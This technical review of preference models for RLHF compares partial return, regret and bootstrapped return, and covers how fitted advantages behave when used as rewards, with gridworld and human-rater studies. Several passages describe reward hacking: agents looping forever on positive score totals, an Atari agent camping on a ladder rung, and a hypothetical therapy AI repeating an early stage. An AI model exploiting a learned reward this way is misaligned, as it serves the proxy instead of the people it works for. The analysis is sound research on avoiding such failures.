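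Partial return can also rank the worse segment higher. In another of their examples, one segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape incurs a penalty within its segment, so the segment that ends just before the crash has the higher partial return.

### One loss for reward and advantage

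Knox and colleagues put partial return and regret into a single formula in 2023:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(sum of g over the steps of A − sum of g over the steps of B)

The fitted function g is the reward if raters judge by partial return, and the optimal advantage if they judge by regret. The fitting code is the same in both cases, so whether g is called a reward or an advantage matters only when the developer uses it, either by maximising its sum over time or by taking the action with the highest g in each state.

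The other two models nearly fit the formula as well. Change in expected return is a sum over steps of

reward + V\*(next state) − V\*(current state)

because every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Here g has to take the next state as an input. Bootstrapped return is the same sum with V in place of V\*, plus V(start), and that extra term cancels when both segments begin in the same state.

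A developer who thinks raters judge regret may still want a reward function, perhaps because the environment will change later. Training one is harder, because the network outputs a reward but the loss is computed from the regret which that reward implies. Regret depends on optimal values, which change every time training adjusts the reward. In 2022 Knox and colleagues avoided solving the task again at each update by calculating in advance what a set of policies would encounter, then using the best of those policies under the current reward to approximate the optimal one. This works in a small gridworld, but finding a usable approximation for language models is an open research problem.

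### Good decisions and lucky outcomes

Regret and change in expected return agree on the grid because each move always has the same result. They can differ when outcomes are random. Knox and colleagues describe a task with one decision, between a safe action that earns 0 and a risky action that wins 9 half the time and loses 10 otherwise. The risky action loses 0.5 on average, so the safe action is optimal.

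| Segment | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action, wins | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Risky action, loses | −10 | −10 | 0.5 |
| Safe action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rater who judges by partial return or change in expected return will almost always choose the winning gamble over the safe action. A rater who judges by regret will choose it only 38% of the time, because gambling was a mistake regardless of the outcome. This rater is also indifferent between the winning gamble and the losing one.

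The two accounts differ by a luck term. At each step, luck is the reward plus the optimal value of the state that actually followed, minus Q\*, the action's average value. Change in expected return equals negated regret plus luck. Luck averages zero, so an action's average change in expected return is its optimal advantage. In the example, this is (9 − 10) / 2 = −0.5.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as separate models for this reason. In its example, a delivery van enters a tunnel and comes out at a random exit, one of which has a sheep in the way and carries a penalty of 50. If the van comes out near its destination, the outcome is good even though the decision to enter the tunnel was bad.

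In a conversation, luck comes from how the user responds. Suppose that guessing the battery in the laptop example is right one time in five, and that a right guess immediately earns 10, which gives the same average immediate reward of 2 as before. A rater who sees the user reply "that fixed it" sees a change in expected return of 10 + 1 − 5 = 6, compared with an average of 0 for asking about the screen. The regret of guessing is still 2. If raters judge by results, the reply they prefer can therefore depend on whether they see the user's next message.

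### When the models agree

With certain outcomes, there is no luck, and negated regret equals partial return + V\*(end) − V\*(start). The difference between the numbers for segments A and B is then

[partial return of A − partial return of B] + [V\*(end of A) − V\*(end of B)] − [V\*(start of A) − V\*(start of B)]

If the segments start in the same state, the last bracket is zero. If both end the task, both end values are zero because no reward can follow. When both conditions hold, only the partial returns remain, so raters who judge by partial return and raters who judge by regret make the same choices with the same frequencies. Raters who judge by bootstrapped return do too, if they know that nothing follows. Certainty is necessary, because the models disagree about the gamble even though its segments share a start and all end the task.

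Requiring segments to end the task is stricter than necessary, because two segments that finish in the same state have equal end values, which also cancel.

Two complete answers to one prompt, with no further turn, meet all the conditions. They start from the same prompt, the text of each answer is fixed, and nothing comes afterwards. The optimal value of the prompt is the reward of the best possible answer, so

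optimal advantage of an answer = its reward − reward of the best answer to that prompt

The term subtracted from reward to get advantage depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. If the Ramaphosa answer has a reward of 2 and is the best available, and the Zuma answer has a reward of 1, their optimal advantages are 0 and −1. The gap is 1 whether raters judge reward or advantage, and the predicted preference for the Ramaphosa answer is 73% in both cases. The result is the same if each token is treated as an action, because the token-level advantages add up to the advantage of the complete answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues likewise observe that the differences between preference models disappear when language models are trained in a single-step setting.

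The agreement depends on what the rater takes the task to be, which the training code does not determine. Even when training ends after one response, a rater reading "What does the screen show?" may well think about what the user will say next. That rater would also count the reward for the second reply, which is at best 5 after the question and 1 after the guess. The guess has the higher partial return, 2 to 0, but the question has the higher total once later rewards are included, 5 to 3.

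Researchers sometimes choose comparisons that avoid the dispute. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated preferences between whole runs of a task instead of short segments, so that a wrong preference model would not confound its tests. However, one label for a long run gives little information about which steps mattered.

### What regret-based choices reveal

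Knox and colleagues proved in 2022 that choices based on regret contain enough information to recover optimal behaviour. They call a preference model identifiable if a learner that assumes the model and fits its choices perfectly always arrives at a reward function and discount factor with the same optimal policies as the rater's.

The conditions are demanding. Every possible pair of segments of some fixed length must appear infinitely often. Raters must choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time, and split evenly when regrets are equal. The learner must know how the environment works and be able to consider any reward function and any discount factor. Raters' choices don't have to be noisy, and any noise doesn't have to be logistic.

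The proof uses the fact that regret is never below zero, and that a segment has zero regret only if all its actions are optimal. A reward function that fits perfectly reproduces the raters' choice probabilities, so it ranks all segments as they do, with the zero-regret segments at the top. Since the data include every segment, those top segments contain every optimal action in every state. Any reward function that fits perfectly must therefore make the same actions optimal.

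Partial return has no such guarantee, and they found three situations in which the choices it produces don't determine the optimal policy. One is when segments contain a single action, because the discount factor then has no effect, as in the comparisons of single replies discussed earlier. Another is when tasks can end early. Adding 2 to every reward on the grid changes −1 per step to +1, so the best plan becomes avoiding the goal forever. But this adds the same amount to any two segments of equal length, so every comparison between them comes out as before.

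The last failure occurs when raters make no mistakes. In the gamble, they rank the win above the safe action and the safe action above the loss whether winning pays 9 or 11, although gambling is optimal only at 11. If raters instead made errors with logistic noise, the difference would in principle show up in their choices. They would choose the safe action over the win about once in 8,000 comparisons at 9, and once in 60,000 at 11. Knox and colleagues call reliance on noise of one exact shape an undesirable crutch, and with errors this rare, it is hard to disagree.

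The theorem is a reason to want raters who judge by regret, but it is not evidence that they do. It also guarantees the right policies only for the environment in which raters made their comparisons. The fitted reward may be the optimal advantage itself, which depends on that environment, so it could lead to the wrong actions if the environment changed.

### Regret and the policy that acted

The optimal advantage of an action assumes that everything after it goes as well as possible. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, object that this is not what regret ordinarily means. Regret compares the best achievable return with the return actually achieved, and the latter depends on the policy that produced the behaviour. Writing π for that policy, they define

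negated policy-dependent regret = Qπ(state, action) − V\*(state)

where Qπ is the expected return from taking the action and then continuing with π. The optimal advantage has Q\* in place of Qπ.

Suppose one assistant asks about the laptop screen but handles the answer badly, so its second reply earns 1 instead of 5. Another guesses the battery and follows up as well as possible. A rater who judges by optimal advantage still prefers the question 88% of the time. A rater who judges by negated policy-dependent regret prefers the guess 88% of the time, because the negated regrets are 1 − 5 = −4 for the question and 3 − 5 = −2 for the guess.

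Cho and colleagues also calculated the gap between the two quantities. They work in a setting where the agent earns a bonus, weighted by a number α, for keeping its choices random. There,

Q\* − Qπ = α × expected sum of KL(π, optimal policy) over all later states

with later states discounted as usual. The gap is zero if π acts optimally from the next state on, and grows with every later state in which π departs from the optimal policy.

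They worry about data from a mixture of policies. Segments from a weak policy may make one state look attractive while segments from a strong policy favour another. A learner that assumes an optimal policy produced every segment must attribute the conflict to randomness in the environment, so it learns an incorrect model of the environment. They recommend recording which policy produced each segment. On six simulated robot-arm tasks with data from policies of mixed skill, their method succeeded more often on every task than one based on the optimal advantage. The labels came from a trained program that estimated regret, so the result is evidence about learning from such choices, not about how people choose.

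A rater probably couldn't judge by policy-dependent regret from a short segment alone, because the segment doesn't show how the policy would continue. *SP3O* (2026) partly answers this objection by assuming that raters understand only what happens under the policy they are evaluating, and that they can learn this by watching it. They would need to know less than if they had to know optimal play. The dispute doesn't matter for a final answer with no further turn, because nothing follows in which one policy could do worse than another.

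### Separating goals from beliefs

The regret account also assumes that the rater is right about the environment. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider this a serious weakness, since one reason to build AI systems is to get help with decisions that people make badly. The bootstrapped return account allows the rater's expectations to be wrong.

In their example, a robot searches a grid for treasure and receives a reward of −1 per step. In segment A, the robot moves one step left, to the edge, and in segment B it takes two steps in another direction. One rater thinks the left edge is a dead end. Another thinks the grid wraps round, so a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. With invented numbers for the raters' expectations, the bootstrapped returns might be as follows.

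| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater who sees a dead end | −1 + 3 = 2 | −2 + 6 = 4 |
| Rater who thinks the grid wraps | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 6 = 4 |

The two raters want the same thing but choose differently. Suppose the left edge really is a dead end. If a learner knows this and assumes that the second rater judges advantage correctly, it can explain that rater's choices only by inferring a large reward at the edge. A learner that assumes the rater judges bootstrapped return can leave its reward estimate unchanged and infer that the rater expects high return from that state.

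The data can separate rewards from the rater's expectations because a state's V counts only when a segment ends there. When two segments end in the same state, V cancels, so comparing them reveals the rewards. Once the rewards are known, comparing segments with different end states reveals what the rater expects.

Marklund and Van Roy support this with a theorem based on two axioms. The first is that some reward function captures the rater's preferences over complete futures, including uncertain ones. The second is that the rater prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it. The rater may imagine that future using false beliefs, but the point where a segment ends must have only a temporary effect on it. Under these axioms, some pair of functions r and V accounts for all the rater's choices between segments, and in any such pair, r captures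 the rater's preferences over complete futures.

A test of the method used a five-by-five grid and two simulated raters who shared a goal, one of whom believed the grid wrapped around. The method recovered the shared reward function from either rater's choices to within an average error of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, using about 15,000 comparisons of short segments. Learning was slower when expectations were large relative to rewards, and faster when both segments ended in the same state. Both simulated raters followed the bootstrapped-return formula exactly, which no person would do.

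They also worked out what happens when the learner assumes the wrong model. The table shows whether they found that unlimited data would yield a reward function that matches the rater's goals, if the learner knows how the environment works.

| Rater judges by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
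| Regret, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The "No" in the first row shows that reading a reward as an advantage can also do harm. In their example, staying in a good state gives slightly less reward than leaving it, but leaving leads to a bad state where every action gives a reward of -1. Raters who judge single steps by partial return prefer leaving. A learner that takes this preference for an advantage, which would already include later consequences, therefore chooses to leave.

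The "No" at the bottom left is there because the learner mistakes means for ends. A chess player may prefer a segment in which the opponent loses the queen because it makes winning more likely, and a learner that assumes the player is judging partial return will attach reward to capturing queens. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the special case in which the rater's expectations are the true optimal values, so the rater's choices reflect anticipated as well as realised reward.

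Ordinary language-model comparisons cannot separate a reply's reward from the rater's expectations about what follows it. Each segment is a single reply that leads to a different conversation, so the two quantities always appear added together. Separating them would require comparisons of longer stretches of conversation, with some starting or stopping partway through others.

### What each model demands

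Partial return is the easiest account to use. The developer fits one function, never has to compute an optimal value, and can draw on the large body of work that already assumes partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, whose own group proposed the main alternative, say that this simplicity and existing work keep it appealing. It needs no assumption about what raters know, but it does assume that they ignore everything outside the segment, which Knox and colleagues think people rarely do.

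Regret requires the most of raters, who must recognise a good decision and give credit for it even when it turns out badly. If they do, their choices can identify the optimal policy even without noise. Regret is also simple to apply when the developer needs only a policy, since g can be used directly. Recovering a reward is harder. In the 2022 experiments, Knox and colleagues found that training was slower than with partial return and the loss was unstable, even though there were only six reward features to fit.

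Change in expected return suits raters who care how things turned out and know what the final situation is worth. Like partial return, it has trouble with the gamble, where a developer can't tell from error-free choices whether the risk was worth taking. Bootstrapped return allows for raters' mistaken beliefs and includes partial return as the case where V is zero everywhere. A developer unsure how raters judge therefore loses little by assuming it, provided there is enough data to fit a second function.

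## An advantage function used as a reward: proofs and gridworld simulations

If raters judge by regret, the fitted score estimates the optimal advantage, and a developer can simply take the highest-scoring action in each state (greedy use). Standard reinforcement learning code instead treats the score as a reward and looks for the policy with the highest total over time (summed use). Knox and colleagues found in 2023 that summing exact advantages does no harm, even though each one already takes the future into account. With fitted advantages, however, they found that the outcome can depend on a constant that the comparisons leave undetermined.

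### When the best score in every state is zero

Suppose that the highest reward available in every state is exactly 0. No single reward is positive, so no sequence of rewards can add up to more than 0, and the optimal value V\* of every state is at most 0. But every state also offers some action with a reward of 0. An agent that always takes such an action collects 0 at every step, so V\* is at least 0. It follows that V\* is 0 in every state. An action's optimal value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next, so

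Q\*(state, action) = reward + γ × expected V\*(next state) = reward + γ × 0 = reward

The action with the highest reward therefore also has the highest optimal action value. An agent that considers only the next reward does as well as one that plans ahead, and the discount factor γ makes no difference because it always multiplies 0.

The optimal advantage meets the theorem's condition by definition, since it is 0 for the best action in each state and never positive. If a developer uses exact advantages as rewards, the best policy takes a zero-advantage action in every state. This policy is also the best one under the reward the raters had in mind.

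In a task with one state and two actions, "finish" gives a reward of 10 and ends the task, while "wait" gives a reward of −1 and returns to the same state. Without discounting, the best plan is to finish at once, so the state has a value of 10. Finishing has an action value of 10, and waiting once before finishing has an action value of 9, so the advantages are 0 and −1. An agent that sums advantages gets −1 for every wait and 0 for finishing, so it finishes at once, whatever the discount factor.

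There is one exception in undiscounted tasks. If waiting carried no penalty, both actions would have an action value of 10 and an advantage of 0. An agent could then wait forever and never collect the 10, even though every action it took had the maximum value. Any penalty for waiting, or a discount factor even slightly below 1, would make waiting the worse action.

This also means that a developer with exact advantages doesn't have to guess γ. With raters who judge by immediate reward, a developer would have to guess, because their comparisons of single replies don't determine γ. In the laptop example, if raters give future reward full weight, a model trained by reinforcement learning on their advantages will ask about the screen even with γ set to 0.

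### Advantage as a shaped reward

An agent that receives a reward only at the end of a long task learns slowly, so developers often add bonuses for progress. This is called reward shaping, and it can backfire. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* recounts a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to steer a bicycle received rewards for moving closer to a goal. It learned to circle the goal at varying distances, collecting rewards indefinitely without arriving.

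Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that never changes the best policy. The developer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to each reward:

shaped reward = reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back loses the same amount. Without discounting, the potentials of all intermediate states cancel. If the potential is 0 once the task is over, the bonuses change the total reward by −Φ(starting state). That amount is the same for every policy, so the policies keep their order. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the same idea as a rule that the bonuses must add up to zero around any path that returns to its starting state, so the bicycle agent earns nothing by riding in circles. Ng and colleagues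 also proved that any bonus not based on a potential changes the best policy in some environment.

They singled out V\* as an especially good potential. The shaped reward is then

reward + γV\*(next state) − V\*(current state)

and its average over possible next states is Q\* − V\*, the optimal advantage. In the finish-or-wait task, the single state has a potential of 10 and the end has a potential of 0. Finishing has a shaped reward of 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, and waiting has −1 + 10 − 10 = −1, which match the advantages above. When outcomes are random, the shaped reward for a particular step also includes the luck term discussed earlier, which averages zero.

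An exact advantage is therefore the original reward plus very helpful bonuses, and the agent can choose well by looking only at the immediate reward. Knox and colleagues suggest this may be why methods built on the partial-return assumption have worked so well, even though they consider that assumption a poor description of how people choose.

### Adding an offset

A fitted score needn't have a maximum of 0 because, as shown earlier, adding the same offset to every action in a state doesn't change the predicted comparisons between them. The action values of finishing and waiting, 10 and 9, differ by 1, and so do their advantages, 0 and −1. With either pair, raters are predicted to prefer finishing 73% of the time. An agent that picks the action with the highest score finishes at once with either pair. An agent that maximizes the sum of its scores finishes at once with the advantages but waits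 with the action values, because each wait adds 9 to its total.

| Plan | True return | Sum of advantages | Sum of action values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait once, then finish | 9 | −1 | 19 |
| Wait ten times, then finish | 0 | −10 | 100 |
| Wait forever | −∞ | −∞ | +∞ |

For each plan that finishes, the sum of advantages is the true return minus 10, as the shaping result predicts. In the last column, each wait adds 9 because the agent collects the value of being able to finish every time it returns to the state, even if it never finishes.

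An offset much smaller than 10 is enough to cause this. If the scores are c for finishing and c − 1 for waiting, waiting forever is the best plan whenever c is above 1. Discounting prevents this only when it is severe. With scores of 10 and 9, waiting forever has a discounted total of 9 / (1 − γ), which exceeds 10 for any γ above 0.1. At γ = 0, summed use and greedy use are the same, as in language-model training that stops after one reply.

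An offset can also make an agent quit too early. Suppose the best plan in some state is to stay there indefinitely, and the advantages are 0 for staying and −1 for leaving, which ends the task. An offset of −0.5 changes these scores to −0.5 and −1.5. An agent that maximizes the sum of its scores then leaves immediately, because each step it stays lowers the total by 0.5.

Comparing segments of equal length that start in different states reduces the ambiguity to one constant shared by all states, but it cannot determine that constant, and a large enough value can cause the same failure. On the grid where every step has a reward of −1, a step away from the goal has an advantage of −2 and the step back has an advantage of 0. The round trip totals −2, which is also its true reward, since potentials cancel around a loop. Adding a constant c to every score changes the total to −2 + 2c, so when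 c is above 1, the agent gains by pacing back and forth forever.

A constant added to the reward at every step is harmless when every episode has the same length, because it then adds the same total to every policy's return. Knox and colleagues think this may partly explain why researchers often force tasks to run for a fixed number of steps.

Some offsets leave the best policy unchanged. In the finish-or-wait task, finishing remains best for any c below 1, even though adding c to both actions is potential-based shaping only when c is 0. Skalse and colleagues extended the 1999 result by identifying every reward change that preserves the best policies in a given task. However, a developer who sees only comparisons does not know whether the fitted offset is one of them.

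### Recording what happens after the end

As a partial remedy, Knox and colleagues (2023) treat the end of a task as an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where every step earns 0. Segments can then continue past the end, which gives the comparisons a fixed zero point.

In the finish-or-wait task, one three-step segment might be "finish" followed by two steps in the absorbing state, and another "wait" three times. Their regrets are 0 and 3, so a rater who judges by regret prefers the first segment about 95% of the time. With an offset of c, the first segment's total score is c, because the two absorbing steps add nothing, and the second's is 3(c − 1). The difference, 3 − 2c, equals the difference in regret only if c = 0, so these comparisons determine the offset. With c = 10, the reward model would predict that raters almost always prefer the waiting segment.

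Raters who never make mistakes reveal less, since their choices show only which segment has lower regret. Comparing "finish" followed by two absorbing steps with "wait", "finish" and one absorbing step gives a gap of c − (2c − 1) = 1 − c. The order is correct only if c is below 1, which in this task is enough for a summing agent to finish at once.

Knox and colleagues tested the remedy on 30 randomly generated gridworlds, each 5 to 10 cells high and 3 to 15 cells wide. Every step gave a reward of −1. Some cells held small additional rewards or penalties, one cell ended the task successfully, and in some grids other cells ended it in failure. A program generated all the preferences using the exact optimal advantages. Each segment consisted of three random steps. In one condition, the researchers discarded any segment in which the task ended before the last step and drew another. In the other,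 they kept these segments and filled the remaining steps with absorbing transitions.

The caption to their graph of the results contradicts the text and almost certainly swaps greedy and summed use. According to the caption, the absorbing transitions significantly improved greedy use and had almost no effect on summed use. The main text says they had no noticeable effect on greedy use, and the appendix says summed use performed poorly without them. The version that Knox and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2024 has the same caption, but one of its main findings is that summed use works in tasks of varying length only with the transitions added to the data. Theory also supports the text, because a shared constant cannot affect greedy use.

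With the labels corrected, absorbing transitions significantly improved summed use at every training-set size except the smallest, 300 comparisons. For greedy use, the only detectable difference was at 30,000 comparisons, and the statistical evidence for it was much weaker. The transitions also moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, more so with larger training sets, but did not bring it to 0.

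### Loops and unwanted endings

A developer could enforce the theorem's condition by subtracting each state's highest score from all the scores in that state. Knox and colleagues tried this in 90 small gridworlds, three or five cells high and one or two wide, and found no difference between choosing the highest-scoring action in each state and maximizing the sum of scores over time. The theorem guarantees that result, so the experiment is mainly a check of the implementation.

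They advise against subtracting the maximum in practice, because it can lead the agent to the wrong choice if the raters were judging by immediate reward. In the laptop example, guessing earns an immediate reward of 2 and asking earns 0, while the best second reply earns 1 after guessing and 5 after asking. Summing these rewards correctly favours asking, by 5 to 3. After the subtraction, guessing scores 0, asking scores −2 and both of the best second replies score 0, so the agent guesses. A developer who is confident enough that the scores are advantages to subtract the maximum could instead have the agent choose the highest-scoring reply at each step, without reinforcement learning.

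Knox and colleagues also did a larger set of runs without the subtraction. In 60 of the 90 small grids, the best policy eventually ends the task. In the other 30, each step in an empty cell gives a reward of 1, and the best policy keeps moving forever. They fitted scores to 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons, with segments one or two steps long, and with or without noise in the simulated choices. In 75 of the resulting 1,080 runs, acting greedily on the scores performed differently from maximizing their sum.

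Their explanation concerns the loop with the highest total fitted score. If that total is positive, an agent that sums scores avoids ending the task, because it can repeat the loop forever and increase its total without limit. If it is negative, the agent ends the task, because continuing forever would lower its total without limit. Whether this helps depends on whether the best policy ends the task. The table shows which method should perform at least as well as the other in each case.

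| Highest loop total | Best policy ends the task | Best policy never ends the task |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Greedy use | Summed use |
| Negative | Summed use | Greedy use |

Maximising the sum of the fitted scores can work better than acting greedily on them, because the bias that summing introduces sometimes corrects fitting errors. Suppose the best policy is to keep moving, but in one cell the fitted score wrongly favours an action that ends the task. A greedy agent that reaches that cell takes the action, whereas a summing agent has a reason to stay away if a loop elsewhere has a positive total score.

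All four entries in the corresponding table are reversed in both the preprint and the AAAI version. As printed, the table shows summed use doing better when a positive loop traps the agent in a task it should finish. This contradicts the reasoning beside the table, so its labels also appear to be swapped.

Of the 75 runs that showed a difference, 73 matched the hypothesis. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal and less than 0.1 apart, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal policy scores 1. The agreement is strong, but much of it follows from arithmetic, since an agent that maximizes an undiscounted sum of rewards has no reason to leave a loop with positive total reward. Knox and colleagues leave open the harder question of why some fitted scores contain a positive loop and others do not, so their hypothesis explains a failure once a developer has found the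 loop but doesn't predict it from the training data.

### Learning speed

If advantages are shaped rewards, an agent should learn faster from them than from the true reward. Knox and colleagues tested this in 100 gridworlds with Q-learning, a method that estimates action values by trial and error. Agents learned fastest from the exact optimal advantage, then from a score fitted to 100,000 error-free comparisons, and slowest from the true reward.

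The settings partly explain the size of the benefit. Every estimate started at 0, and each trial replaced the estimate for an action with the reward received plus the discounted value of the best-looking next action. When the reward is the exact advantage, the best next action always has an estimate of 0, so one trial of an action gives its correct value. With the true reward, information about the goal must spread backwards from cell to cell. The researchers also tuned the settings on ten of the fitted scores, which may have put the true reward at a disadvantage.

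Knox and colleagues report in the AAAI paper that acting greedily on the fitted score did better than every version with Q-learning. The greedy agent needs no further training. A Q-learning agent, which sums the score as a reward, takes time to train and makes bad moves as it explores, even when it ends up with the right policy.

### When values are used as rewards

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* presents a case in which mixing anticipated reward into the reward function is disastrous. This seems at first to conflict with the result that advantages preserve the best policies, since advantages also contain anticipated reward.

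The example has three states. The agent starts in a common state, which has a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to an instrumental goal, which has a reward of −1 and is useful only because it leads to the terminal goal. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M and leads back to the common state. The agent tries to maximize its average reward per step.

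With ε = 1/15 and M = 20, an agent that always tries to move on averages a reward of 1.12 per step, the highest possible. A state's value here is how much extra reward an agent can expect from starting there rather than in the common state, whose value is set to 0.

| State and choice | True reward | Value of the state | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state, stay | 0 | 0 | −1.12 |
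| Common state, try to leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal, stay | −1 | 16.76 | −2.12 |
| Instrumental goal, move on | −1 | 16.76 | 0 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.88 | 0 |

If a developer uses the values as rewards, staying at the instrumental goal yields 16.76 per step, while moving on whenever possible averages only 2.10, because the agent then spends most of its time in the common state. The agent therefore stays and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average possible in this environment.

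With these numbers, the agent gets stuck even when its reward is only 13% value and 87% true reward. The paper proves that the same failure occurs for any fixed share of value, however small, if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

The optimal advantage does not cause this failure, because it subtracts the value of the state the agent started from and therefore depends on the change in value. The value does not change while the agent stays put, so staying at the instrumental goal has an advantage of −2.12. Without this subtraction, using value as a reward rewards the agent just for being in a promising state.

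A fitted score can leave out that subtraction. Suppose raters compare single steps from the same starting state and judge them by bootstrapped return with correct expectations. The reward for the starting state cancels, so their choices depend only on the values of the two states reached. The paper proves that, with unlimited data, the reward model learns the value function plus a constant if it assigns one number to each state and the comparisons link all the states. In the example, using this fitted function as a reward traps the agent at the instrumental goal whenever M is above about 1.08.

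Raters who judge by change in expected return make exactly the same choices, since the value of the shared starting state cancels too. A reward model that scores the whole step could fit those choices with the change in expected return, which is safe to sum, or with the value of the state reached, which is not. The two differ by an offset that depends only on the starting state. The two papers therefore agree. Exact advantages preserve the best policy, but comparisons from a shared starting state do not determine whether the fitted function is an advantage or a function with an unsafe offset. The finish-or-wait agent that sums action values makes the same mistake as the agent stuck at the instrumental goal.

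*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives two conditions that together make an environment vulnerable. States with high reward must be hard to revisit, and some states with high value must be easy to revisit but give rewards well below average. A 2018 study of Atari games by Ibarz and colleagues contains a real example. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key and complete the level. The learned reward function rewarded being near the top of the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. A score that counted only changes in value would have given the agent nothing for staying there.

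The paper also gives a hypothetical example of an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on professional therapists' choices between transcripts. Treatment often starts by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer periods. A reward model that gives credit for the first small success could lead the system to repeat that stage forever, especially since a cured patient stops coming and provides no further reward. The paper's theorem on mixtures of reward and value covers only the three-state example. The paper says real reward models are unlikely to be an exact weighted average of the two, and leaves a broader theorem to future work.

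### Small grids and simulated raters

The simulations by Knox and colleagues isolate the effect of summing because they remove almost every other difficulty. A table holds a separate score for each action in each cell, so an error in one cell doesn't spread to similar cells as it can in a neural network. Greedy use on a grid only requires comparing four moves, but for a language model it requires searching an enormous space of replies, often by reinforcement learning over tokens, so much of the simplicity would disappear.

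A program that followed the regret model exactly made all the comparisons, which favours greedy use. If the raters had judged by partial return, greedy use could have led to the wrong actions, as it would with the guess in the laptop example. The results therefore show what happens when a developer mistakes advantages for rewards, but not how often real scores are advantages.

The averages also understate the worst failures. A policy that never ends a task can get −1,000 or lower on the standard scale, and Knox and colleagues counted every result below −1 as −1 so that a few such policies would not dominate the mean. They also fitted each score once, with a single random seed. They warn that even with absorbing transitions, summing the fitted score as a reward often introduces an arbitrary bias towards seeking or avoiding the end of a task. In a conversation, such a bias would favour prolonging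 the exchange or cutting it short.

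## Studies of how people compare behaviour

Studying human raters is harder than simulating them, because an experimenter can't compute a segment's partial return or regret without knowing the reward function the rater has in mind. Knox and colleagues solved this in 2022 by teaching raters a reward function before asking them to compare segments.

### The delivery study

Raters watched a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Each move cost 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Some cells held a coin worth 1, which stayed in place, or a roadblock that cost 1. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep cost 50, and either ended the task. The instructions gave these amounts in dollars and described the goal as making the most money. Raters drove the van themselves on practice maps, and then twice on the map that appeared in the comparisons.

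Each rater then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three moves long, and answered "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. They deliberately included many pairs for which partial return and regret lead to different preferences. Suppose two vans each start six moves from the destination. One drives three cells straight towards it, for a partial return of −3. The other moves onto a coin, off it and onto it again, which gives a partial return of −1 but leaves it seven moves away. A rater who judges by partial return prefers the second van 88% of the time. A rater who judges by regret prefers the first van 88% of the time, because it can still earn 45 in total, while the second can now earn at most 43.

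Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They removed 58 who did badly on a test of the rules, and 35 more who had preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 made 1,812 comparisons. The table shows how well each preference model predicted these comparisons, after the researchers fitted a scale for the rewards. The last column converts the loss into a typical probability that the model assigned to the rater's answer.

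| Preference model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Three free weights | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret's lead is small for any one comparison, but over all 1,812, the raters' answers are about e⁸⁵ times as probable under regret as under partial return. This ratio overstates the evidence, since answers from the same person aren't independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. The low probabilities are partly due to the "same" answers, on which no model can do better than a 50/50 prediction.

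The model in the last row gives separate weights to the segment's partial return, the value of its first state and the value of its last state. Partial return, regret and bootstrapped return with correct beliefs are special cases of this model, so the fitted weights show which one is closest to how the raters chose.

| | Value of first state | Partial return | Value of last state |
|---|---|---|---|
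| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return, correct beliefs | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to the raters' answers | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

Raters gave almost as much weight to where a segment ended as to the rewards inside it, which partial return cannot explain. However, the weight they gave to the first state was about halfway between what regret and bootstrapped return predict. The study is therefore strong evidence that raters considered more than the rewards inside the segment, but weaker evidence that they judged by regret in particular. It couldn't distinguish regret from change in expected return, because the result of every move was certain.

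### Training on the raters' choices

Knox and colleagues also fitted reward functions to the choices and computed the best policy for each one. They called a policy near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random play scores 0 and optimal play scores 1. With about 180 comparisons or more, both the regret model and the partial-return model always produced near-optimal policies. With about 90 or fewer, the regret model did so more often. They then tried the learned rewards on 100 other maps with the same rules. The two models did about equally well at some training-set sizes, and the regret model did better at the rest. With roughly 90 and 360 comparisons, the partial-return model failed about twice as often as the regret model.

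The partial-return model did this well only with extra data. The researchers first collected 1,437 comparisons, and the policy trained on them under partial return scored −12.7, far worse than random. The regret model scored 0.999 on the same data. They then collected 375 more comparisons solely to improve the partial-return model's results, including some in which one van finished earlier than the other. Without those early-finish comparisons, the score returned to −12.7.

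That failure is weak evidence about how people judge. It comes from the undetermined constant discussed earlier, which would cause the same problem even with raters who followed partial return perfectly. The predictions of individual choices are better evidence because they used the true reward function rather than a learned one.

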